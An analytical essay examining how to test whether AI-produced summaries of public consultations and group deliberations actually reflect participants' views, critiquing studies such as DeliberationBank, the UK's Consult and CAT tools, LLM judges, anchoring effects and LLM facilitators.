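Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the two kinds of statement on nine qualities. They rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative (p = 0.001), less illogical (p = 0.022), less likely to express the writer's own opinion (p = 0.028) and better at capturing the majority's perspective (p = 0.037). Their ratings did not differ reliably on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. With nine comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold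 is 0.05/9 = 0.0056, and only the p-value for clarity and informativeness is below it.

The article's one-page summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities on which outside judges rated the machine higher. This may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, but it fits poorly with the null result on the fair-summary question, which is the more direct measure of fairness.

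The contributors may have noticed something the outsiders missed, or they may just have liked clearer prose. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the contributors rated their agreement and the quality of the argument, while only the outsiders rated the fairness of the summary.

### What "represented" means to the person asked

Anthis and colleagues asked about accuracy and satisfaction separately. Each of their 746 participants personally joined a discussion with AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak for them, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the policy alone. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. But on a ten-point satisfaction scale, they rated taking part themselves 7.6, being represented by an agent 6.9, and the single AI 6.1.

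Participants' judgements of their agent's accuracy explained virtually none of the gap between being represented by the agent and taking part in person. People can feel accurately represented and still mind having an agent take their place. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". If the council asked residents only whether they were satisfied, it might learn more about how they liked the process than about the text.

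The result also depends on which satisfaction question people are asked. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct participation on a general satisfaction questionnaire (0.26 of 0.38 standard deviations). By the same calculation, agents closed 58% of the gap when people compared the processes directly (0.33 of 0.57) and 40% in ratings that people gave during the process (0.08 of 0.20).

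"Does this represent you?" can ask whether the output includes a person's view or whether the output as a whole expresses it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) used a benchmark in which an LLM judge estimates whether a user would feel that an entire response represents their view. The paper changed the question to whether the response contains at least one perspective that matches the user's, because some of its models had been trained to give several perspectives. Suppose the Mill Lane summary reports two supporters and Ben, a baker who objects. Ben might give it 5 out of 5 for including his view, but 2 for how well the whole summary expresses it. A council that wants a record of the consultation should ask about inclusion, and one that wants a consensus statement should ask about the whole text.

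### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025, since revised) collected judgements of this kind on a larger scale. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, covers five two-sided questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five open questions, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion. Five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

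The researchers recruited 4,500 new people to judge the summaries, six per summary. Each person first wrote their own opinion on the question, then rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions and compared it with another summary on the same dimensions.

| Dimension | What the annotator judged |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | How far the summary reflects the annotator's own perspective |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it provides |
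| Neutrality | Whether it gives a balanced and unbiased account |
| Policy approval | Whether the annotator would approve of policymakers using it |

The annotators rated summaries of other people's opinions, not their own. This is like the council summarising the letters from Asha, Ben and Carol, then asking Farida, who had not written, whether the summary reflected her perspective. She might give it 4 because Ben's deliveries resemble her own. Her rating would show that the summary fits someone in the neighbourhood, which is useful if the council wants to hear from people who did not write. But it would not show that the model used anyone's letter, because the default summary might have suited her equally well.

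In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, simulated people rated how well policies represented their perspective. They gave 4.65 out of 5 to their own group's policy and 3.97 to a policy from a group they had no part in. Simulated people can't replace residents, but the result suggests that a policy can get a high rating from someone who contributed nothing to it.

### Scoring summaries with a trained judge

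To test more models without recruiting more people, the researchers trained an automatic judge, DeliberationJudge, by fine-tuning a small language model, DeBERTa, on 3,600 of the annotations. They kept 900 for testing. Given the question, one person's opinion and one summary, DeliberationJudge predicts a score on each of the four dimensions. Each judgement takes about 0.03 seconds.

They then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of the original opinions, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion that had gone into it. Unlike the human ratings, these scores relate to the people whose opinions were summarised. In the Mill Lane example, the judge would predict how Asha, Ben and Carol would rate the summary, based on how people like Farida had rated summaries of other people's opinions. Real contributors may be harder to please, because they know which points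 they sent in and will look for them.

Average scores across the four dimensions ran from 0.550 for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini. The researchers call differences of less than 0.1 modest, but the differences look small partly because of the scale. To fit ratings and comparisons together, the researchers stretched the rating scale to run from −1 to 7 and then converted it to 0 to 1, so a score s corresponds to a rating of 8s − 1. On the original five-point scale, the lowest average is 3.40 and the highest is 3.98, more than half a point apart. The true spread could be wider, because a model trained on noisy ratings tends to predict values close to the average.

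Another result raises doubts about what the scores measure. The scores rose as the number of input opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. If they mainly reflected whether a person's opinion got into the summary, they should have fallen as more opinions had to fit into it. The average score includes informativeness, which may well improve with more material, but the pattern suggests that a summary can score well by being broad and well made.

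When a model summarised 100 of the 300 opinions on a question, the other 200 were left out. The judge could also score the summary against those 200, and the difference between the average scores for the two groups would be an exclusion gap like the one Bakker and colleagues measured. The researchers used the judge to compare minority opinions with others, but they report no comparison of included opinions with excluded ones.

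### How far to trust an automatic judge

DeliberationJudge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human judgements. General-purpose LLMs stayed below 0.4 without worked examples, and the best of them on average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. These correlations are easier to interpret as the chance of putting two people's ratings in the right order, which can be calculated if the scores roughly follow bell curves.

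| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| DeliberationJudge, on the ten original questions | 0.48 | 67% |
| A general LLM at the 0.4 ceiling | 0.40 | 64% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, average | 0.20 | 57% |
| DeliberationJudge, representativeness on two new questions | 0.20 | 57% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

Even the trained judge would be wrong about one pair in three, so a council should not use it to tell Ben whether the summary represents him. Its lead over general models also depends on having seen thousands of annotations on the same ten questions. GPT-5, given five worked examples, scored 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. The trained judge's correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, and a council's question will nearly always be new. *Pluralistic Alignment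 in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of work in this area, recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly where a perspective is unfamiliar to the judge.

Averages over many opinions are safer, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers tested this by ranking the five original summarisers by human ratings and by DeliberationJudge. The two rankings matched perfectly on informativeness, but their correlation on representativeness was 0.60. Of the 120 possible rankings of five models, 21 (17.5%) would match the human ranking at least that well by chance. The judge may be able to rank models by how well they represent people, but five models are too few to show it.

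Some of the disagreement behind the correlation of 0.48 may come from inconsistency in the annotators' ratings rather than from the judge. Each annotator rated a summary once, from their own perspective, and might have given a different rating the next day. If only half the variation in ratings is stable, even a perfect judge could not exceed a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). Bakker and colleagues' data can be used to estimate this limit because participants rated every statement twice, but DeliberationBank's design doesn't allow such an estimate.

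Other studies report much higher agreement between LLMs and people, but on easier questions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three LLM judges and three human readers assessed what stance each text took. The LLMs' median verdict had a correlation of 0.85 with the human median, and the human readers' correlation with one another was 0.77. Readers can find a text's stance in the text itself, whereas a summary's success in satisfying a particular resident depends partly on things the resident never wrote down.

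*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) seems to contradict this, since its LLM judge agreed with people 90% of the time about which of two answers was more personalised and useful. But those people were nine computer science graduate students reading someone else's profile. Nobody asked the users themselves, so the agreement shows that the judge can match outsiders' opinions, but not that those opinions are right about the user.

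Results may also depend on which judge the researchers pick. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. Two LLM judges decided whether each statement fitted an agent's profile better than a baseline did. When the researchers prompted a model to be specific, its statements beat the baseline in 26% of decisive verdicts according to GPT-5.4 mini and in 87% according to Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers write that agents did not recognise those statements as their own, but only GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts support this. Both judges ranked the platform's own method first, at 62% and 93%.

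*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones, reports a similar problem. When GPT-4o mini labelled a pair of claims as opposing, four other judges agreed only 18% to 33% of the time. Changing the judge also changed the ranking of models, so the researchers declined to interpret the ranking. The models' claims still agreed least with those of labour commenters when the judge changed.

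Averaging several judges' scores helps only partly, because the judges may share the same errors. If three judges all mistake fluent prose for good representation, they are little better than one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate property to test, alongside accuracy, resistance to biases such as a preference for longer answers, and whether an auditor can trace the judges' verdicts.

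### Returning the text for correction

Ratings leave out the most useful thing contributors know, which is what the summary got wrong. If Ben gives the summary 2 out of 5, the council learns that he is unhappy but not why. Letting him correct it gives the council that reason and a better summary. The planning tool in Greater Cambridge already lets people amend the summary of their own comment, and interview researchers have long used a similar practice called member checking.

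*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a thorough version of this check. Twelve interviewees read a 15-page report and discussed every finding with the researchers, who asked whether it reflected the interviewees' experience, whether anything was inaccurate or overstated, and whether anything relevant was missing. These questions are about accuracy and completeness, so they test fidelity much more directly than a rating of agreement does.

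*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) applied member checking to an analysis that used AI. One researcher coded the interviews, used ChatGPT to draft preliminary summaries of the themes, and presented the findings to four of the five interviewees. They contradicted some claims and qualified others, and several examples in the final paper came from that session. But when the researcher later used Claude to check quotations against the transcripts, it found several attributed to the wrong participant. Either the interviewees had not seen those quotations or they had not noticed the mistakes. Contributors can reliably check how a text represents their own views, but Ben can't know whether Carol said what the summary attributes to her, or whether most residents support the closure.

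Member checking requires an interview with each person, which is impractical for a council with 600 respondents. Low and colleagues tried a lighter approach on Habermolt, a platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes in a memory file and writes opinions from them, often while the user is away. Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the agent's rankings of candidate statements and any statements it has written. Every week, the platform emails each user the recent action by their agent that an LLM judge considered most likely to misrepresent them.

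Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their opinions or may never have checked them. Some opinions probably needed correcting, because in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions that agents had written unprompted opened with the same four words. The platform also cannot distinguish edits that fix an agent's mistake from edits that reflect a user's change of mind. Only the first kind is evidence of poor fidelity, and Low and colleagues suggest asking users which kind they made. A correction to the memory affects what the agent writes later but doesn't change its existing contributions to other deliberations.

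Because so few people use the edit button, a council would learn more by telephoning 50 respondents chosen at random. It could read each person the summary and their own letter, then ask the member-checking questions. If all 50 answered and none reported a misrepresentation, the rate among all respondents would probably be below 6%, since at 6% a sample of 50 would include at least one person reporting a misrepresentation about 95% of the time. The council could not make such an estimate from 550 people who received an email and did not respond.

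Other proposals would let participants intervene before the text is final. Zaghouani would let them flag any clause that misrepresents them, up to three times per round, with a higher limit for those whose views are under-represented. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the Habermas Machine's predictions of which statements they would prefer, so that participants can correct these predictions before the machine uses them in its simulated election.

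They also propose a way to keep a very large deliberation checkable. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into a final statement. Asha could trace her point about the bus and see at which stage it disappeared by reading 30 texts and the final statement: the ten opinions at her table, the ten table statements in her group, and the ten group statements. Nobody has tried this with a thousand people, and Tessler and colleagues warn that a system optimised for endorsement at that scale might produce short, bland statements, in which Asha would find little to correct.

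## The administrative view: check the output against human analysts

UK officials had to analyse thousands of letters long before LLMs existed, and they have a settled method for it. A few analysts read a sample of the letters and agree on a list of themes. A team then reads every letter, records which themes it raises, and counts how many letters raise each theme. Officials don't test whether withholding a letter changes the count, or ask residents whether they feel represented.

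On the administrative view, an AI tool should meet the same standard as the people whose work it takes over. If it assigns themes about as consistently as trained analysts do, a council that was satisfied with the analysts has little reason to reject the tool. The tool also processes every response, whereas departments sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. Human analysts also make procedural errors that software doesn't. DSIT's *Consult*, an official record of a tool from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes an early test in which two policy advisers made such errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place.

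The tool also keeps a record for each response, so Ben could ask which themes his letter counted towards, which a six-sentence summary would not show. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed record. Its system analysed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission call for evidence and tied every topic it extracted to a verbatim quotation from the submission. A quotation lets Ben check that the tool has not invented his point, though it can't show which of his points the tool left out.

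The labels a tool gives each response are also evidence of whether it uses what people wrote. A tool that ignored the responses would have to give them all the same themes, so it would agree with analysts little better than chance.

### How Consult sorts responses

Consult starts by rewriting the consultation question with added context, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims. An LLM then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It takes the responses in batches, grouped by that label, and lists the themes in each batch. Later steps merge duplicate themes and reword them neutrally, so that "the closure will ruin deliveries" might become "business deliveries".

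Policy staff review this list and can merge, split, add or rename themes. Consult then goes through the responses one at a time and assigns each any number of the approved themes, with a reason. Reviewers see each response beside its themes and correct the themes with tick boxes. In May 2025 the tool ran on GPT-4o. According to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the team is testing it on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

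### Scoring the labels

Evaluators usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) and recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response can have several themes, so the evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the results.

| Letter | Tool's themes | Reviewer's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
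|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Bus access, road safety | Bus access | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Ben | Deliveries | Deliveries, local trade | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Carol | Road safety | Road safety | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.78. A tool that gave every letter the single theme "road safety" would score 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33. Asha's letter never mentions safety, but the tool supplied a reason that supporters of such closures usually give.

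### What the evaluations found

Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six expert reviewers split the responses between them and corrected Consult's themes. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds per response. Consult's average F1 against the corrected themes was 0.76. In an earlier evaluation on a different consultation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other.

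The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water sector in England and Wales, used Consult on its call for evidence. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a government press release, reports F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against two groups of reviewers, and 0.74 for the groups against each other. It also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The second comparison favours Consult, because it is easier to match at least one of two groups than to match a particular one. If agreement means identical themes, Consult could match both groups only when they matched each other, which was 55% of the time, so its average agreement with a single group was at most (83 + 55)/2 = 69%.

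The release also says that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. Those 22 hours allow only 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. Independent Water Commission (2025) explains that the evaluation used a sample. Four campaigns supplied 48,345 of the 50,114 responses, and policy experts individually read the long submissions from bodies such as water companies and regulators.

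A later, larger test used a consultation about health and disability benefits. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

### The Consultation Analysis Tool

The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a separate system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), on Google's Gemini models. Several models propose themes from the shuffled responses, and a further step merges the themes. After human review, the CAT assigns a theme to a response only if most of its models agree. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the tool with human analysts in a blind test, where people analysed the responses without seeing the tool's work, and a non-blind test, where they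 corrected its output.

| | Blind | Non-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| Share of the tool's themes that matched a human theme | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa for the same task | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The department also compared the CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. Its professional researchers coded blind on only one of the ten questions, so that question gives the comparison closest to the standard the administrative view appeals to. The researchers' kappa with each other was 0.77 and the CAT's with them was 0.60, though fifty responses to one question can't settle much. Across all ten questions the average kappa was 0.56 for the CAT and 0.52 between people, which supports the claim that the CAT meets the existing standard, but on eight of those questions the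 people were crowd-workers. On the remaining question, from a survey of Kharkiv residents, the CAT scored 0.92 and the researchers 0.75, but the 0.92 measures agreement with researchers who were correcting the CAT's own answers.

The department checked whether the CAT was less accurate for some groups by relating F1 to age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language, using 3,612 answers to three questions. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in F1 (adjusted R² of 0.001). Accuracy was up to three points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white ones. It was one point lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that could be due to chance. All respondents came from an online research panel, and there were too few people over 70 or without qualifications to analyse separately. The check covered only the assignment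 of themes, so it could not show whether the tool had failed to generate a theme that mattered to one group. Consult's benefits evaluation found similar F1 scores for people with and without a disability (0.819 and 0.815).

### Reviewers who see the tool's answer first

People who see a suggested answer tend to settle near it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured it in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) with 410 crowd-workers who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by an LLM. In one version the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance, much as Consult displays its themes.

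The workers took the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed, and the LLM scored significantly better when the researchers graded it against those labels. The workers weren't careless, since they failed no more comprehension checks than the unaided group and worked no faster. Makinson and colleagues point out that Consult's reviewers spent longer on longer answers. That is evidence of care, but the workers were careful too and were still swayed, so it doesn't rule out anchoring, though policy experts may be harder to sway than crowd-workers.

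For the CAT, F1 was 0.18 higher when reviewers started from its answers than when they didn't. We can't attribute the whole difference to anchoring, because the two comparisons used different questions. The Department for Transport acknowledges the risk of anchoring, but argues that its reviewers in live use knew the policy area and examined the responses themselves. A cleaner test would give the same responses to two sets of reviewers, one with the CAT's answers and one without.

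Anchoring also affects the human baseline in the benefits evaluation, because both reviewers in each pair started from Consult's themes. Suppose each reviewer changed a random 27% of responses. Each would agree with Consult on 73%, but both would leave the same response unchanged only 53% of the time (0.73²). Even arbitrary changes would therefore make Consult look closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. The actual reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time, so their changes probably weren't arbitrary, but the design still favours Consult.

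The baseline and Consult's score also come from different phases, and experts gave more feedback on the themes between the two. A set of campaign responses that Incubator for AI analysed separately shows how much this can matter. In the first phase, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. The evaluators conclude that Consult matches and may surpass human agreement, but they compare Consult's 0.86 from the second phase with the reviewers' 0.48 from the first.

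They also reply, more generally, that no correct answer exists to measure against, because experts disagree about themes and so nobody could get a perfect score. This is a good reason not to demand an F1 of 1, but it makes the human comparison's independence from the tool even more important.

### Themes that come from the question

Anyone could guess some of the themes in the Mill Lane letters from the question. Consult and the CAT both receive background on the consultation before they list themes, so some of those themes may be predictions of what people would say. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) found that GPT-4o's themes were more general than those of human analysts, who tied theirs to specific emotional experiences and identified three themes that the model missed. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared how GPT-5 and human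 coders grouped survey answers, using an index on which 1 is identical grouping and 0 is chance. Repeated runs of GPT-5 scored 0.76 with one another and human coders scored 0.68 with one another, but GPT-5 scored only 0.54 with the humans on themes, so a model's output can be consistent and still differ from what people find.

A simple check is to give the tool the question and the same background but no responses, run it several times, and treat the themes that recur as defaults. The council then takes the themes that analysts found without seeing the tool's output, removes the defaults, and counts how many of the rest the tool found when given the responses. If analysts find 12 themes in the Mill Lane letters and eight are defaults, the council counts how many of the other four the tool found.

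| | Guessable themes found, of 8 | Unexpected themes found, of 4 | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 8 | 0 | 67% |
| First tool | 8 | 1 | 75% |
| Second tool | 6 | 3 | 75% |

Both tools match the CAT's 75%, but the first drew almost nothing from the letters. Overlap with the defaults is acceptable if the tool also finds the themes that nobody could have guessed.

The published evaluations of Consult and the CAT report no such check. It would take little work for the CAT, because the Department for Transport already has themes that human analysts produced blind for 11 questions, and an LLM judge to match them with the tool's. The check could also help to explain why half of the CAT's themes in the blind comparison matched no human theme. The department suggests that analysts missed these themes or thought them minor, or that the model made them up, but it did not test these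 explanations. Analysts could start with the unmatched themes that also appear on the question-only list and read the responses assigned to them.

DSIT tested Consult's theme generation on synthetic responses written to contain known themes. If a model wrote those responses, they probably contain the themes a model would generate by default, so the test can't rule out that Consult fell back on defaults.

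The Scottish reviewers believed that Consult reduced bias because its themes came from the responses, while analysts bring preconceptions. They also had some evidence that the human step had lost themes. They added "Other" to 14% of responses, often because no theme on the approved list fitted, and later found that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original, longer list. In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of responses, which the evaluators take as a sign that the list was reasonably complete. However, a vague theme can also keep that figure low. If the list includes "effects on local business", reviewers can file Ben's letter there without using "None of the above", even though the theme leaves out his half past eight delivery.

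### Stable rankings and lost points

Makinson and colleagues argue that policymakers care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, and that corrections barely altered the rankings. On most of the six Scottish questions, the average theme moved by less than one place, but on four questions, one theme moved four or five places. On the question the evaluators used as an illustration, Consult ranked one theme first with 318 responses, ahead of another with 277. The reviewers reversed that order, counting 250 responses for the first theme and 329 for the second. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged; they were the same three themes, but in a different order.

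A stable ranking is also weak evidence that individual points survived. The Scottish reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and the evaluators still judged the effect on the rankings negligible. If 2,434 corrections hardly changed the rankings, losing Ben's deliveries would not noticeably change them either. The ranking test in the benefits evaluation excluded any theme raised in fewer than 5% of responses. With 5,000 responses to a question, that could exclude a point made by 249 people. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which concerns AI analysis of public comments, cites an argument that evaluators should show what is at stake in disagreements instead of averaging over them. For a consultation, this would mean publishing the themes on which the tool and the reviewers differed most, and reading the responses behind them.

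The CAT has a better way to catch rare points. It separately extracts "golden insights", which only a few people may have raised but which could matter to the policy. Reviewers of the live consultations finished with 749 of these, and the tool had found 90% of them before review. But the reviewers were not blind to the tool's output, and those who read only a sample of responses could easily miss a rare point that the tool had also missed. The department's guidance suggests reading about 120 of 5,000 responses when each of 15 themes appears in at least 5% of them. A sample of that size would miss a point made by 25 people about 55% of the time.

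### Respondents who opt out

In the 2026 local-plan pilots of PlanAI, Greater Cambridge let people opt out of AI summarising. MHCLG reports that about 5% opted out in Greater Cambridge's most recent local plan consultation, and that officers analysed their responses manually. In a consultation the size of Greenwich's, 5% would be 30 people.

Officers could use these responses as an inexpensive blind check by drawing up themes from them before looking at the tool's list. If a theme appeared only in the manual pile, it might be peculiar to people who distrust AI, or the tool might have missed it elsewhere. Officers could find out which by reading a random sample of the other responses. If they instead sorted the manual pile into the tool's existing themes, they would lose this check, and they would still be using a model's categories to report the views of people who had opted out.

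## Does approval show that people's views were used?

Suppose that Asha, Ben and Carol each rate the council's summary 6 out of 7. On the participants' view, the summary has passed because the people it represents accept it. On the experimental view, the council still needs to know how the three would have rated a well-written summary that the model produced without their letters. If they would also have given that summary a 6, the council knows that they like its summary but has no evidence that anybody's letter affected it.

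### A sketch that fitted a whole class

Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 students a questionnaire about hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself". Most of the statements came from a newsstand astrology book.

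The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, 18 gave it 4 and five gave it less, for an average of 4.3. Since 34 of the 39 students gave a generic sketch 4 or 5, a high rating is weak evidence that a sketch was based on a student's own answers. Even if all 39 would have rated a personal sketch that highly, a high rating would only raise the odds that a sketch was personal from even to 39 to 34, or 53%. A low rating would be far more informative, since on the same assumption only a generic sketch could get one.

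Forer also had the students mark each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they accepted 10.2 of the 13. The line about self-criticism was accepted by 38 students, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. One student accepted just five statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire behind it 4. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgements of single statements do. A council could therefore ask residents to mark each sentence of a summary. It would find the sentences that don't fit, but it still couldn't tell which of the others came from the letters, because people also accept sentences that fit nearly everyone.

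Unlike the students in Forer's class, people in a consultation can often compare the result with what they wrote. Ben can check his letter to see whether the summary mentions his deliveries, but few people have a written record of their personality to compare with a sketch. Forer also had no comparison group that received genuine sketches. His experiment shows that people can rate a text highly even when it uses nothing they supplied, but it doesn't show that this often happens with AI summaries.

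### Facilitators in a charity experiment

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's approval of an AI facilitator matches what it does for their group. Groups of three divided a donation among three charities. Each member chose a split privately, discussed it with the group by text for five minutes, and then chose a final split. Every group did this three times with different charities. The $7,200 at stake was real, and groups that agreed more closely had more say in where it went.

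The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies with no facilitator. In one strategy, Gemini summarised the discussion. In the other, it checked for specific problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, and asked questions when it found one. Each group experienced all three conditions in random order.

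| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus during discussion (100-point scale) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' message counts) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

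Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus, which had little room to improve because the median group without a facilitator finished in complete agreement. Participation did not become reliably more equal, and members wrote slightly less when a facilitator was present. Even so, Parisi and colleagues report a statistically significant preference for having one.

People who preferred the summarising facilitator mostly praised the structure it gave the discussion (141 comments), followed by its inclusivity (90). Those who preferred the problem-spotting one mostly praised its questions (134), followed by its inclusivity (106). The paper calls inclusivity the primary reason, which is true only if the two groups' comments are combined. Among people who preferred no facilitator, 239 comments said that the group already agreed. If these came from 239 different people, at least 35% of participants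 preferred the round without a facilitator, about the share expected if people chose randomly among the three rounds. Either some people's comments were counted more than once or the preference for a facilitator was weaker than it sounds.

Parisi and colleagues call the result an "illusion of inclusion". Message counts are crude evidence of this, because a single message can decide the matter, and a facilitator that restates a quiet member's point may help that member without prompting another message. The "felt heard" ratings are better evidence. As in Forer's class, people's general verdict was more favourable than their answers to a specific question. When they explained their preference, many said that the facilitator had included everyone, but their ratings straight after each discussion were no higher with a facilitator than without. Similarly, participants in the first study liked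 Haiku least, yet its average for feeling heard was 4.3, against 4.1 for Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which had each written around five times as many words as the three members put together.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups with the problem-spotting facilitator allocated 5.5 percentage points less to the Global Fund for Women, and groups with the summarising one allocated 3.8 points less. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and testing nine charities under two strategies gives 18 chances of a false positive, but the reported p-values are below 0.001, well under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028. However, those p-values are too small if the tests treated members of the same group as independent, because members usually ended up with nearly the same split.

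Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that facilitators gave extra weight to unusual proposals by repeating them. In one discussion from the first study, about two animal charities and one for orphans, one member had chosen 40/40/20 and another 50/50/0. Gemini restated both, the first member said that 50/50 would be fine too, and Gemini then put 50/50/0 to the group as a proposal. Gemini was using what people said, but it may have given one member's suggestion more influence than the group would have given it on its own. Satisfaction ratings are unlikely to reveal this. In the second study, they averaged 4.5 with or without a facilitator, even though the facilitators shifted the allocations.

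### Trust in the system

People may also rate a text highly because they trust whatever produced it. *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg published in *Science* in May 2025, discusses the Habermas Machine. According to MINT Lab's short summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective and misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. They call for research into how such perceptions affect outcomes.

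According to the letter Pearce quotes in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, two voting rules can produce very different results from the same votes. The votes of five Mill Lane residents are enough to show this.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Close the road | Close it except to deliveries | Keep it open |
| Two | Keep it open | Close it except to deliveries | Close the road |
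| One | Close it except to deliveries | Close the road | Keep it open |

If only first choices count, the exception for deliveries comes last, with one vote to each alternative's two. The Habermas Machine's rule compares options in pairs, and the exception beats each of the others by three to two. Residents who see only the winning statement can't tell that another rule would have produced a different winner.

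This objection counts more against calling the result fair than against saying that the system used people's views, because both rules start from the same five rankings. Trust could still inflate the ratings, although distrust could lower them. Tessler and colleagues note in an essay that people sometimes resist an algorithm's results even when those results are better.

The essay anticipates part of the letter. It accepts that an opaque system can undermine legitimacy, but describes the voting rule as a "transparent lever" that organisers can inspect and adjust, for example to give a minority more weight. It also reports that an analysis of the original experiments found no statistical relationship between bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. This is some evidence that the machine didn't steer participants, but it doesn't show what they thought the machine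 was doing.

Another finding in the essay makes high ratings harder to interpret. When the researchers removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. Because the election selects for approval, it might produce much of that approval even when the drafts are written without anyone's opinions.

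### Tracing and contesting the text

Palomo Hernández (2025) objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine reduces participants to writing opinions and evaluating statements in private. Participants did not choose the questions either. An LLM generated the candidates, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive or extreme responses. People can approve of the best available statement even if they had no say in the options.

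People can also approve of something that none of them suggested. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement was that the government should invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had proposed this. The group may well have thought it a good idea, but an organiser could not have learned from the vote that the idea came from the model.

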